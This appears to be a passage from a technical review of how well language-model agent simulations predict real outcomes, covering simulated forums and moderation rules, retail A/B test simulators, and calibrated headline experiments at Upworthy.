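In the Claude run, engagement with true news rose from 1,120 interactions to 13,508 even though the third-party checker correctly identified no false posts, so catching false posts cannot explain the gain. The cause may be the prompts, which ask agents to watch for false content when fact-checking is on, or variation between runs. In either case, a platform that used these results to choose a fact-checking programme would be relying on an effect that the fact-checking itself did not produce.

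Liu and colleagues compared their agents with people by showing the same 30 posts to 204 participants and 204 agents with matching personas. People liked and shared slightly more, agents commented slightly more, and only the difference in shares was statistically significant. The test measured average reactions to a feed with no moderation, so it could not reveal a problem with the fact-checking results.

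### Thirty simulated months and thirty real ones

The most direct test of realism for a simulated forum is in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, which simulates the technology section of Voat, a defunct Reddit-like site with a far-right user base. The study compares 30 runs, each covering 30 simulated days, with 30 separate 30-day periods from the real forum.

| Average per 30 days | Simulation | Voat |
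|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Opening posts | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Posts and comments per thread | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Mean toxicity, all content (0 to 1) | 0.143 | 0.119 |
| Mean toxicity, opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Mean toxicity, comments | 0.161 | 0.189 |

The simulation matched the real forum's numbers of users and opening posts within the margin of error. This is a modest success, because the researchers had set the rates of joining, leaving and posting using data from other periods of the same forum. The simulation produced too many comments, threads that were too long and too much toxicity overall.

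The overall toxicity figure understates the simulation's error, because simulated opening posts were almost four times as toxic as the real ones while comments were slightly milder. People on Voat mostly shared links in neutral terms and became abusive in the replies, whereas the agents were often abusive in their opening posts.

For a moderation rule, this misplacement matters more than the total. Suppose a forum checks every opening post before publication and removes all toxicity from these posts. Multiplying the amount of each type of content by its average toxicity shows that opening posts carry about 32 per cent of all toxicity in the simulation but only about 11 per cent on Voat. The simulation would therefore make the rule look about three times as effective as it would be on Voat, and make a rule aimed at replies look less useful than it is. A forum with few moderators might then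 assign them to the wrong type of content.

Other mismatches would distort tests of different rules. The most active 1 per cent of users wrote about 30 per cent of opening posts on Voat but 5 per cent in the simulation, so banning a few prolific posters would have far less effect in the simulation. Apart from the difference between opening posts and comments, toxicity in the simulation did not build up as a thread went on, which the researchers attribute to the agents' lack of memory. A rule that locks heated threads would therefore have little effect there.

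Much of the toxicity also comes from the personas, which assign each agent a level of toxicity. In a separate set of 10-day runs, replacing these personas with neutral ones cut average toxicity by 47 per cent and left the number of comments almost unchanged. The researchers take this as a sign that tuning can correct the error. It may, but few forums have years of complete records to tune against, and a tuned simulation has to be checked again on other data.

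### Polite models and uncensored ones

The Voat team used an uncensored model because ordinary models are too polite to simulate Voat users. Safety training, which teaches models to avoid harmful output, pulls simulated arguments towards consensus. According to *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, it also skews the actions agents choose, and researchers may mistake the result for real social behaviour.

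Earlier research found that false news outperforms true news among people, but it did not among Liu and colleagues' agents. The agents mostly ignored false posts even without fact-checking, which the team attributes partly to safety training. The simulation therefore lacked much of the problem that fact-checking is meant to solve.

Researchers can prompt a model to misbehave, but then they are deciding how much abuse there will be. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025), discussions reached human levels of toxicity only when the prompts told some agents to act as trolls. Adding trolls made the other participants more toxic only if their own prompts told them to respond to provocation. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that agents could also turn toxic when the prompt included toxic tweets by the user they were imitating, and warned that more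 accurate behaviour may mean weaker safeguards.

Using an uncensored model does not remove the need for such choices. Fidone and colleagues used one and tested three prompts, comparing the spread of the agents' toxicity scores with that of real Reddit comments on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. A prompt that did not mention toxic language scored 1.37, one that allowed it scored 0.57, and one that told agents to adjust it to their persona and situation scored 0.07. They sensibly kept the third, but this makes the amount of abuse in COSMOS an input to the simulation, so it cannot count as evidence that the simulation is realistic. The choice of model matters too, as the simulated news feeds showed.

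The main alternative is training on real posts, as Huang and colleagues did. *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks* (Münker, Schwager and Rettinger, 2025) measures how much this helps by having a small model imitate real X users in English and German. It scores each imitated reply from 0 to 1 by how much its wording overlaps with the real one. Training raised the score from 0.02 to 0.24 for English replies, but only from 0.005 to 0.02 for German ones.

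For moderation, a more important test is whether imitated replies are offensive when the real ones were. In English, training raised the correlation between real and imitated replies from 0.38 to 0.57 for offensiveness and from 0.23 to 0.50 for hate speech. In German, the hate speech correlation fell from 0.16 to 0.04, although the researchers doubt that their English-trained classifiers work well on German.

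Münker and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether a user would reply to a post. It was right 98 per cent of the time in English and about 70 per cent in German. The English figure comes from a test in which the user had replied to half the posts. If a real user answers one post in a thousand, an error rate of 2.2 per cent would produce about 22 false replies for every real one, so a simulated forum built on this classifier would contain far too many replies.

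One recommendation is that researchers test agents against real data before simulating anything, and simulate only the setting in which they tested the agents. This advice is hard to follow for moderation, because a new rule changes the setting.

### Real moderation changes as a test

None of these systems has predicted the result of a real moderation change. The rule-based simulator of Verdolotti and colleagues comes closest. Removing the users that four detection methods ranked as the worst spreaders had similar effects in simulated and real data. But the researchers only deleted the real users from an existing dataset, and no platform had banned them.

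Suitable experiments do exist. Grüning and Katsaros report two on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, each with 100,000 users. In the first, the platform hid comments that users had reported and a model had judged offensive, which cut views of offensive comments by 12 per cent. In the second, it scored posts and comments as soon as they appeared and hid the toxic ones, which cut views of offensive posts by 95 per cent. Neither filter significantly changed how often people visited or how much they wrote. People who saw less offensive content did not post less of it themselves. The samples were large enough to detect very small effects.

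COSMOS would probably fail this test. The toxicity of its agents' replies has a correlation of 0.39 with that of the posts they answer, and agents became more toxic when the researchers put the five most toxic ones in a forum with the least toxic. A simulator in which toxicity spreads this way should predict that hiding offensive posts makes everyone else more civil. On Nextdoor, people saw only about two offensive comments a month among some 330 comments in total, so they had little toxicity to pick up. Nextdoor's members also use their real names, so the result may not carry over to an anonymous forum. A simulator would have to get the amount of abuse right before its predictions about how toxicity spreads meant anything.

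Warnings also have a human benchmark. Grüning and Katsaros describe a large randomised trial on Twitter, in which asking people to reconsider an offensive reply reduced both those replies and later offensive tweets. They also describe a Facebook study in which removing a comment and notifying its author made similar comments less likely, while silently hiding it had no significant effect. A simulator reproduces the silent-hiding result automatically, because an agent that receives no notice gets the same prompt as before. The size of a notice's effect is harder to predict. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) adds that users behave better after a removal when moderators explain it, so a simulator should also distinguish a notice with an explanation from one without.

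Mass bans can serve as a test even though they were not randomised. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) estimates that after Reddit's "Great Ban", a mass closure of communities, 15.6 per cent of the affected users left the platform and the rest became 4.1 per cent less toxic on average, while a small group became much more toxic. Agents in COSMOS cannot leave in protest or return under another name after a ban. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) notes that bans often displace harmful behaviour instead of ending it. A simulation of a single forum would miss the displaced abuse and make the ban look successful.

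The simulations in *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) take the effects of individual moderation actions from studies of real users, then calculate when a platform should intervene, how widely, and with which combination of actions. This avoids using a language model to predict how an angry person reacts to a warning, the question these systems have the least evidence on. The method can only cover actions already studied in real users.

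## Online retail: simulated users against 67 past A/B tests

Online shops have an archive of finished A/B tests, which the moderation researchers lacked. In *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, Hut and Masoero (2026) checked a simulator against 67 past marketing tests at Amazon. This is a better check than rerunning one famous experiment, because a simulator is unlikely to match dozens of results by luck and the model has probably never read about a company's internal tests. Retail is also easier to simulate than a social network, because the banner one shopper sees has little effect on other shoppers.

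The simulator predicted the right direction in 70 per cent of the tests, but a forecaster who always guessed that the new version would win would have been right in 57 per cent. The simulated effects were also far too large.

### An agent for each customer

Each test compared existing marketing on a busy page of a large online shop with a version that had new text, images or layout. The outcome was the click-through rate, the share of people who clicked. Most real effects were small. The new version was worth launching in about a third of the tests and harmful in about a third, and the remaining tests were inconclusive.

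For each test, Hut and Masoero randomly selected 1,000 participating customers and built one agent from each customer's behavioural profile. A general-purpose language model, with no extra training, then simulated each customer's response. In their illustration, the persona is a 35-year-old frequent shopper who likes electronics. The old banner offers free shipping on orders over $25, the new one offers members 20 per cent off, and the model predicts whether this person would click.

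Every agent judged both versions in random order. The simulated effect is the share of agents that click on the new version minus the share that click on the old one.

### Two sources of error

Hut and Masoero split the simulator's total error into two parts. To do this, they use the full simulated effect, the effect the simulator would produce with an agent for every customer in the test instead of 1,000 agents.

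simulated effect − true effect = (full simulated effect − true effect) + (simulated effect − full simulated effect)

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from simulating people's behavior inaccurately. The second is the subsampling error, which comes from simulating too few agents. Suppose a new banner really raises the click-through rate by 0.1 percentage points, a simulation of every customer would show a rise of 1.5 points, and a simulation of 1,000 of them happens to show 1.9. The total error is 1.8 points, of which 1.4 is approximation error and 0.4 is subsampling error. Adding agents can remove the subsampling error but doesn't reduce the approximation error.

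Showing each agent both versions reduces the subsampling error, because both sets of answers then come from the same personas. It made the standard errors about 2.4 times smaller, which would otherwise take nearly six times as many agents, and raised the share of correctly predicted directions from 65 to 70 per cent. A company can reduce the number of agents it needs further by drawing more of them from customer groups whose behaviour varies a lot. Hut and Masoero calculate that this improves efficiency by only a few per cent for clicks but can make revenue estimates two to five times as efficient, because a few customers spend far more than the rest.

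The approximation error is harder to fix. A profile built from past behaviour does not record what the customer wanted that day, so even a perfect model of behaviour would miss something. The larger problem is that the agents responded too strongly to differences between banners, as Shirani and Bayati's agents did to messages about voting. The average error was several times the median real effect. Hut and Masoero suggest that language models make more decisive choices than people when little is at stake. They also warn that agents running on one model may share mistakes, which would make the calculated standard errors too small.

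### How good is 47 out of 67?

The real tests are noisy too, so when an effect is small, a second run of the same experiment can easily have the opposite sign. Hut and Masoero estimate that two runs would agree 69 per cent of the time.

| Forecast | Right direction | Tests out of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 33 or 34 |
| Always "positive" | 57% | 38 |
| Second run of the real experiment | 69% | 46 |
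| Simulator | 70% | 47 |

Hut and Masoero treat 69 per cent as the ceiling for any forecast that contains no more information than a second experiment. A forecast that always gave the true direction could do better. If one run finds the true direction with probability p, two runs agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting this to 0.69 gives p of about 0.81. The perfect forecast would therefore match the recorded result in at most about 54 of the 67 tests.

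The simulator's score of 47 is roughly halfway between 38 and 54. The simulator is very unlikely to be as informative as a real experiment on many customers, because it badly misjudged the size of the effects. Part of the score may be luck, since its standard error is 6 percentage points, or about four tests.

Another part comes from the simulator's tendency to predict positive effects. Most of the recorded effects were positive, so a simulator that usually predicts positive effects will score above 50 per cent even if its predictions ignore what is on the banner. One that answered "positive" at random nine times in ten would be right in about 37 of the 67 tests. The advantage grows with the share of positive effects. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that published collections of A/B tests contain so many positive results that always choosing the changed page is right about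 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

A positive lean alone cannot take the score above 38, however. The simulator beat "always positive" by nine tests, so nine more of its negative forecasts must have been right than wrong. If it made 15 negative forecasts, 12 were right and 3 were wrong. If it made 29, 19 were right and 10 were wrong. Hut and Masoero do not report how many it made, although the positive lean suggests a smaller number. The number matters to a company that uses negative forecasts to decide which designs to drop, because it would lose three good banners in the first case and ten in the second.

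Two other measures are less favourable to the simulator. Sign overlap compares probabilities instead of yes-or-no predictions. If the real test implies a 60 per cent chance that the effect is positive and the simulation implies 99 per cent, the score for that test is 1 − 0.39 = 0.61. The simulator averaged 0.70. A forecaster who answered "50 per cent" every time would have averaged 0.75, because the real tests often implied probabilities near 50 per cent. The simulator did worse because it exaggerated effects, which pushed its probabilities too close to 0 or 100 per cent.

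The same overconfidence hurt the simulator's launch decisions. Hut and Masoero classed a version as a launch if the chance of a positive effect was above 66 per cent, as harmful if it was below 33 per cent, and as inconclusive in between. The simulator's decision matched the real one in 41 per cent of tests (27 or 28 of the 67), while picking among the three decisions at random would match about 22. The difference is only slightly larger than the standard error. About a third of the real tests were inconclusive, and a simulator that rarely gives an inconclusive result will get most of those wrong. Hut and Masoero conclude that the uncorrected simulator is not yet useful for launch decisions.

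### Does the correction add information?

Hut and Masoero then tried calibrating the agents' answers with data from before each test began. They simulated that earlier period, when everyone saw the old version, and compared each agent's answer with what its customer had done. From this they fitted a formula that converts agents' answers into realistic click rates. They then simulated the test itself and applied the formula to the answers. On the 16 tests where they tried this, the squared error (after subtracting the noise in the real tests) became about 77 times smaller, so the typical error became about nine times smaller.

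The improvement is large, but the method can produce it without learning anything about banners. Suppose that before the test, customers whose agents answered "click" really clicked 3 per cent of the time, and customers whose agents answered "no click" did so 1 per cent of the time. The formula replaces each "click" with 3 per cent and each "no click" with 1 per cent. If 30 per cent of agents click on the old banner and 40 per cent on the new one, the calibrated rates are

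old banner: 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.6%

new banner: 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 1% = 1.8%

Calibration shrinks the simulated effect from 10 points to 0.2. With yes-or-no answers, as in Hut and Masoero's illustration, it multiplies the effect by a number that is fixed for each test, here 0.02. It therefore cannot correct an effect that points in the wrong direction unless the agents' answers ran opposite to the real behaviour of the customers they simulate.

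The multiplier also depends on how well the agents predict which customers click, whereas the test measures how customers respond to a change of banner. Data from the earlier period can't show that response, because nobody had seen the new version. If the agents' answers had nothing to do with what their customers did, the two groups of customers would have the same real click rate, the multiplier would be zero, and the calibrated simulator would predict no effect in every test. Its squared error would still fall steeply, because the real effects were small and the uncorrected predictions were huge.

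A "no effect" baseline would therefore be the natural comparison. It predicts zero for every test, so its error is the size of the real effects. If the calibrated simulator has about the same error, calibration has only shrunk its estimates towards zero. A clearly lower error would mean the simulator had some information about which banners work. Hut and Masoero do not report this comparison for squared error. Their closest comparison uses sign overlap, where forecasting no effect amounts to answering "50 per cent", and that answer beat the uncorrected simulator. A second useful baseline would be the average effect in the other 51 tests, much like the one Vivalt used for economics trials.

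Calibration may still be worth doing, because a company that knows its simulator exaggerates needs some way to put the results on a realistic scale. The multiplier also differs between tests and is larger where agents track the customers they simulate better, so calibration could help rank designs from different tests. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) sets out conditions under which calibrated outcomes recover the human effect.

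A company previewing a new banner would also have to predict who will see the page, which nobody knows exactly before a test begins. The rerun avoided this problem because Hut and Masoero built their agents from customers who had taken part in the real test. They call predicting this group the main missing piece for practical use. They add that screening by simulation could filter out designs that help infrequent shoppers or under-represented groups, whom the simulator may model badly.

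### Four more favourable reports

Other teams report closer agreement with real tests. *SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system from the e-commerce company Shopify whose agents browse a live online shop, and a second *SimGym* paper (Li, Malik and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on more shops. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*, by another Amazon team (Benomar, Łajewska and colleagues, 2026), describes agents that rate screenshots of marketing designs. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) presents ContextSim, which simulates users of recommendation services, and *AGENT A/B* (Lu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentA/B, which simulates shoppers on Amazon.

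| Study | Real tests | Measure and result | Baselines reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelo and colleagues (SimGym) | 20 shops, before and after a redesign | Direction of change in add-to-cart rate: 69%; correlation 0.64 | Cut-down versions of the simulator |
| Li and colleagues (SimGym) | 50 shops, randomised | The same measure: 77%; correlation 0.55 | Cut-down versions of the simulator |
| Benomar and colleagues | 40 tests with clear results | Direction: 75% for clicks, 80% for subscriptions | One model call without a persona: 45% and 65% |
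| Bougie and colleagues (ContextSim) | 55 tests on a food platform | Rank correlation for pages visited: highest of the simulators compared | Other simulators |
| Lu and colleagues (AgentA/B) | 1 test | Direction of change in purchases: matched | None |

None of the five papers reports how often "always positive" would have been right.

### SimGym

SimGym builds its personas from each shop's visit records. It sorts past visits into five types, works out what each type of visitor looks for and how sensitive they are to price, and gives every agent a kind of product to shop for. An agent opens the shop in a browser, reads the page and looks at a screenshot, then clicks, searches or leaves. SimGym then compares the share of agents that add something to the cart under the old and new designs, using 600 agents per shop.

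The first version has weak human data. Castelo and colleagues compared customers before and after merchants changed their shop's design. They excluded shops where promotions, prices or seasons might have interfered, but this cannot rule out other causes as reliably as random assignment. They also chose shops where the add-to-cart rate had measurably changed. With only 20 shops, the standard error on 69 per cent is about 10 points, so the result is compatible with chance.

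Li and colleagues replaced this with randomised tests at 50 shops in 16 countries. Their 77 per cent figure has a 95 per cent interval of 66 to 87. SimGym did clearly better than always guessing "positive" if 57 per cent of the redesigns succeeded, as in the Amazon tests, but no better if 80 per cent did, as in some published collections.

The correlation of 0.55 is more convincing, because predicting the same positive effect for every shop would not produce it. SimGym's agents therefore seem to pick up something about which redesigns work, although the interval is wide (0.32 to 0.72) and the correlation does not show whether the predicted effects are the right size.

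The cut-down versions are weak baselines, so beating them shows that the removed parts are necessary but doesn't show that the whole simulator is useful. Without the shopper profile, the simulator got the direction right in 44 per cent of shops, and without a memory of the visit in 42 per cent. In the version without memory, 71 per cent of the agents whose behaviour diverged got stuck in navigation loops.

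Li and colleagues also had easier tests than Hut and Masoero. They kept only shops with plenty of traffic and substantial visual changes, while the Amazon tests involved subtle changes to marketing. The published results cover only the "skimmers", a group that makes up about a quarter of all visits. Changes in this group's behaviour correlated at 0.75 with changes across the whole shop.

### Agents as judges

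Benomar and colleagues also made the task easier by keeping only tests whose real result was reasonably certain. These were 40 of more than 90 candidates, 20 on clicks and 20 on subscriptions. This removed many near-ties of the kind that lowered the Amazon scores, so the 75 and 80 per cent are not comparable with Hut and Masoero's 70. The sample is also unsuitable for estimating how well the simulator would do on a company's next test, because nobody knows in advance which tests will have clear results.

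The team built 935 personas from the records of highly active customers, tried four ways of asking the question, and kept the best. When each agent saw the two versions side by side and rated them from 1 to 10, the simulation got the direction right in 15 of the 20 click tests. When each agent rated one version at a time, which is closer to what real customers experience, it was right in 8 of 20, fewer than the 10 expected from guessing. The side-by-side set-up works more like a panel of judges than a simulated population, because real customers see only one version.

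Choosing the best format on the same tests used to score it also makes its score higher than it would be on new tests. Each of the 20 tests changes the score by 5 percentage points, and different tables in the paper give 70, 75 and 80 per cent on clicks for what appears to be the same set-up. The choice of model also mattered. With the side-by-side ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 78 per cent of all 40 tests right, whereas Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model from the same company, got 60 per cent.

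The baseline without personas is a useful comparison because it needs only one call to the model and no simulated customers. The full system got six more tests right than the baseline on clicks and three more on subscriptions. With 20 tests for each, these differences are suggestive. Adding personas does not guarantee improvement, since those containing only demographic details did worse than the single call on subscriptions, at 30 per cent. On public ratings of books, jokes and films, accuracy rose with the size of the real difference. Benomar and colleagues recommend using the results to rank designs, and trusting them least when the real effect is close to zero.

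### One test with a statistical error

AgentA/B has the thinnest evidence. Lu and colleagues gave 500 agents Amazon's normal panel of search filters and another 500 a shorter panel without the less relevant options. The agents made 403 purchases with the normal panel and 414 with the shorter one. The paper reports this difference as significant (chi-square 5.51). If each purchase came from a different agent, which seems likely from the rates of 0.81 and 0.83 per session, the correct value is about 0.8, and chance could easily produce a difference that size. For a difference this small to be significant, the test would need about 2,400 agents in each group, which would cost roughly $14,000 at the prices Lu and colleagues paid.

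The company ran a parallel test on two million real customers, and Lu and colleagues report that the effect was in the same direction as the agents' result. They do not give the size of the human effect, and one match in direction is weak evidence, as it was for the two voting messages.

They also conclude that agents and people make similar shopping decisions, although agents searched 1.4 times per session and people 6.4 times, and agents bought 0.81 items per session and people 0.62. Even a closer resemblance would be weak support for the simulated treatment effects, because Li and Ji found that realistic responses did little to predict accurate treatment effects, and that choosing models and prompts for realism could make the effects less accurate.

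### Choosing settings for a live service

ContextSim tries to make agents more realistic with a program that generates a daily schedule for each one, including times, places, moods and budgets, and works out when and why the agent would open a recommendation service. The agents run on a small open model that Bougie and colleagues trained to explain users' past choices.

For the comparison with 55 past tests on a food platform, ContextSim used one agent for each real user and gave it only information from before the test. It simulated each recommendation strategy and ranked the strategies by the average number of pages the agents visited. Its rankings matched the real ones more closely than those of three earlier simulators.

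This measure appears to compare levels of use, whereas an A/B test measures the difference between strategies. Some tests will have included heavier users than others, and the agents start with those users' histories. A simulator could therefore rank the outcomes well without correctly predicting which strategy was better. A simple check would be to predict each outcome from the same users' average page visits in the previous month.

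Unlike the other teams, Bougie and colleagues used their simulator, ContextSim, to choose settings for a live recommendation system. Users viewed a 0.521 share of recommended items under the existing settings, 0.535 under settings chosen by a standard accuracy measure, and 0.589 under those chosen by ContextSim. This tests the simulator as a screening tool with a real outcome and a sensible baseline, and the 13 per cent gain over the existing settings is large. The paper does not report margins of error or whether users were randomly assigned to the settings, so some of the gain could reflect differences between the users or the periods compared.

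## Headlines: when a simulated effect can stand in for a human one

The retail teams could use customer records to correct their simulators, but a correction that fits past behaviour may still fail on a new banner. Persson and colleagues at Spotify set out the conditions under which a corrected simulated effect equals the human one, then tried the correction on real headline experiments.

The approach comes from medicine, where trials often measure a surrogate, an early outcome that stands in for a later one, as blood pressure does for strokes. In a simulated A/B test, the model's answer is the surrogate for what a person does. The model's answers only have to track human behaviour closely enough for a formula to translate one into the other, so the model does not have to behave like a person.

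That formula is the calibration function, written μ. For people with characteristics X to whom the model assigned answer S, μ(X, S) is their average real outcome. A company estimates μ from an experiment on people in which it also ran the model for every participant. It then simulates the new policy and computes

effect on people = average of μ(X, S) under the new policy − average of μ(X, S) under the old policy

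Both averages run over simulated users only. Everything the formula contains about real behaviour comes from the earlier experiment, through μ.

The result is correct if two conditions hold. Surrogacy means that the policy affects people only through what the model's answer captures, so among people with the same characteristics and the same model answer, the version they saw makes no further difference to the outcome. Comparability means that the link between model answers and human outcomes is the same in the new case as in the earlier experiment, and that the earlier experiment included users and answers like the new ones. Without such users and answers, there would be no data for estimating μ.

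These conditions are weaker than requiring identical behaviour. A simulator that overstated every effect tenfold could satisfy both, because μ would shrink its estimates to the right size.

### An invented example

Suppose a model gives every headline a score between 0 and 1, and past tests show that

human click rate = 0.005 + 0.02 × score

A new headline raises the average score from 0.40 to 0.50. The formula turns these scores into click rates of 1.3 and 1.5 per cent, so the calibrated effect is a rise of 0.2 percentage points. If both conditions hold, a large test on people would find the same rise.

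Now suppose the new version also carries a striking image, which raises the real click rate by another 0.3 points, to 1.8 per cent. The true effect is now 0.5 points, but the calibrated estimate is still 0.2 because the prompt contains only text. Surrogacy fails because the image affects clicks without affecting the model's score.

Comparability can fail even when the model is given all the information. If the company moves its headlines from a news feed to phone notifications, the same increase in score might bring only half as many extra clicks as before, so the formula becomes 0.005 + 0.01 × score. The real rate then rises from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent, half the predicted gain.

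### What calibration recovered at Upworthy

Upworthy, a US website that drew most of its readers from Facebook, ran 32,487 randomised tests of headlines and images between January 2013 and April 2015, and researchers later published the results. Persson and colleagues used them to study one "policy", phrasing a headline as a question. They dropped the tests with a known randomisation fault and compared the two most-shown versions in each of the others. In 417 of these tests, one headline was a question and the other was not.

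They asked GPT-4o-mini to predict how often a typical Facebook user of the period would click on each headline, and averaged ten answers. Among real readers, phrasing a headline as a question lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. That is a sizeable drop, since the average click rate in Upworthy's tests was 1.52 per cent, according to *LOLA* (2024).

| Estimate | Effect of a question, in points | Share of the human effect |
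|---|---|---|
| Real readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Model, uncorrected | −0.045 | 39% |
| Straight-line calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The last two rows use methods that combine many decision trees and can fit curves as well as straight lines. Persson and colleagues write that these methods close the gap, by which they mean the remaining difference is no longer statistically significant. The random forest still misses about a third of the effect. It differs from the human result by 0.037 points, with a margin of error of about ±0.06, so the data are consistent with both a perfect correction and one that misses most of the effect.

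The uncorrected model responded too weakly, unlike the turnout and retail agents, which responded too strongly. This is probably because models overestimate the appeal of question headlines. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026), another analysis of Upworthy's tests, found that a small version of Alibaba's Qwen favored question headlines, which real readers tend to avoid. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly showed a penalty for questions, but it was less than half the size of the real one.

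Some of the improvement from calibration may not come from the language model. The calibration also used each headline's length, the week of the test and the number of versions in it. The two headlines in a test share the week and the number of versions but can differ in length, so a random forest could predict part of the human effect from length alone. Persson and colleagues do not report a calibration without the model's answers, which would show how much those answers contributed. This matters because Jung and An found that a simple text classifier trained on past clicks picked winning headlines slightly more often than Opus 5.5 did.

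Upworthy was also a favourable place to test comparability. The researchers fitted μ on four-fifths of the tests and applied it to the rest, so the "new" headlines came from the same site and years and had the same readership. They found no sign that the model had memorised the headlines, which would be the most obvious form of data leakage.

Their surrogate was one generic reader instead of a simulated population, which may have helped. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) compared a panel of ten demographic personas with a generic-reader prompt on 188 Upworthy tests, collecting the same number of scores from each. With GPT-4.1, the generic reader picked the winning headline 62 per cent of the time and the panel 42 per cent. With a small Gemini model, the figures were 55 and 39 per cent. The study tested only one fixed panel and does not identify why the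 generic reader did better.

### Noise, failed checks and a bound too wide to use

The randomness in a model's answers weakens the calibration. With a straight-line formula, the estimated effect shrinks towards zero by the factor

R = V ÷ (V + N ÷ K)

V is the variance of the model's typical answer across cases with the same characteristics, N is the variance of repeated answers to one question, and K is the number of answers averaged. If N equals V, a single answer gives R = 0.5, and the 0.2-point rise in the invented example is estimated as 0.1. Averaging ten answers raises R to 0.91 and the estimate to 0.18. The estimate shrinks because random variation in the answers doesn't correspond to changes in human behaviour, so the fitted formula gives the answers too little weight.

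At Upworthy, most of the gain from averaging came from the first few answers, and Persson and colleagues expect five to ten to be enough in many cases. In an artificial example they made very noisy, the true effect was 0.30. The estimate was 0.02 with one answer per person and 0.28 with 200. Averaging removes only random error, so it doesn't correct a model's bias toward headlines phrased as questions.

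A company with old experiments can also look for evidence against surrogacy. It fits μ on some of them, applies it to others, and checks whether the average prediction matches the average human outcome for each version. In the invented example, if earlier tests had included such images, this check would show predicted clicks of 1.5 per cent against real clicks of 1.8 per cent. Persson and colleagues call it a falsification test because it can provide evidence against surrogacy but cannot prove it.

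They fitted μ on the earliest 333 of the 417 question tests and checked it on the last 84. The linear model missed the real click rate by 0.20 points, far more than chance would produce. The random forest missed by 0.08 and the boosted trees by 0.07, both within the margin of error. Still, 0.08 points is about two-thirds of the effect they were trying to measure. The error would cancel out of the estimated effect if it were the same for both headline versions, but the Upworthy check pooled the versions and could not show whether it was.

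For comparability, the researchers derive a limit on the error that arises when the new cases look unlike the old ones:

largest possible error = 2 × B × (D₀ + D₁)

B is the largest value the outcome can take. D₀ and D₁ measure how far the mix of characteristics and model answers has shifted since the earlier experiment for the old and new versions, from 0 (no shift) to 1 (no overlap). The two distances between the early and late Upworthy tests were 0.83 and 0.82. With B set to 1, a click rate of 100 per cent, the limit is 330 percentage points. A click rate can't change by more than 100 points, so the limit is uninformative. To guarantee an error below 0.1 points, both distances would have to be below about 0.0003.

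The actual error was at most 0.013 points. The limit is so loose because it allows for the worst possible calibration function and counts harmless changes, such as a drift in click rates that affects both versions equally. Large distances are still a useful warning that a company is applying μ to unfamiliar cases.

### New policies and later outcomes

Persson and colleagues conclude that random assignment makes the results of a test on people correct, while the results of a simulated test are correct only if certain assumptions hold. These assumptions are hardest to justify for new policies, where old experiments offer little evidence and simulation would save the most.

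The argument is sound, but newness is a matter of degree. Jung and An trained the small Qwen model on click records from before October 2014 and tested it on 2,892 pairs of later headlines with clearly different click rates. It picked the headline with the higher click rate 86.5 per cent of the time, against 53.7 per cent for the untrained model. Every test headline was new, yet what the model had learned about Upworthy's readers carried over. For time spent watching short videos, similar training reached only 56 per cent, barely above chance, probably because a text description omits most of what keeps people watching.

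A company therefore needs to know how well simulated effects have predicted real ones across many similar changes. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that surrogacy within each experiment does not establish this. The model's score might explain clicks perfectly within every test, yet a higher score could bring more clicks in one test and fewer in the next.

Schultzberg, a co-author of the Spotify framework, had GPT-4o-mini rate how clear Upworthy headlines were about what readers would get. After a correction for sampling noise, differences in the rating explained 2.3 per cent of the variation in the real effects of 183 headline changes on clicks. Under the paper's decision rule, a change launches without an A/B test only if the chance that it fails to help is at most 10 per cent, and all 183 changes still needed a test. The weak link is partly due to the question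 the model was asked, since clear headlines need not attract clicks. But even in a hypothetical case where simulated effects explain 60 per cent of the variation, the rule would launch 14 per cent of changes, drop 6 per cent and test the other 80 per cent.

A company that skips tests also can't learn whether the link still holds, so Schultzberg recommends sending a random share of the changes that pass the simulation to an A/B test anyway.

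Headline writers have the long record of similar experiments that this approach needs, but they can also test a headline on people cheaply. A platform considering its first rule on AI-generated posts has no such record. The Spotify framework also assumes that the treatment one user gets doesn't affect other users, which is reasonable for headlines but usually wrong for feeds and moderation.

A platform may want to know whether people will still use it in a year, but the simulation predicts today's clicks. The model's answer then has to be a good surrogate for clicks, and clicks have to be a good surrogate for continued use. A misleading headline can raise clicks but drive readers away, and choosing headlines by simulated clicks would favor it even if the simulation were perfect. Predicting long-term effects from short-term ones is already difficult in experiments on people.

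One way to reduce the risk is a small human pilot of the new policy. Persson and colleagues size it by minimising

cost per pilot user × pilot size + number of users × loss per user × chance of a badly wrong estimate

In an invented example, a platform has 10 million users, a bad launch loses $0.10 per user, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the simulation is badly wrong. The expected loss is $200,000. If a pilot of 20,000 people at $1 each cuts that chance to 5 per cent, the expected loss falls to $50,000, or $70,000 including the cost of the pilot. Higher stakes and less familiar policies justify larger pilots, up to an ordinary A/B test.

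### Adding simulated answers to a test on people

A safer use of the model is to make a human experiment more precise. In prediction-powered inference, researchers simulate a large population, run the experiment on a random sample of it, and compute

estimate = simulated effect for everyone + (human effect in the sample − simulated effect for the same sample)

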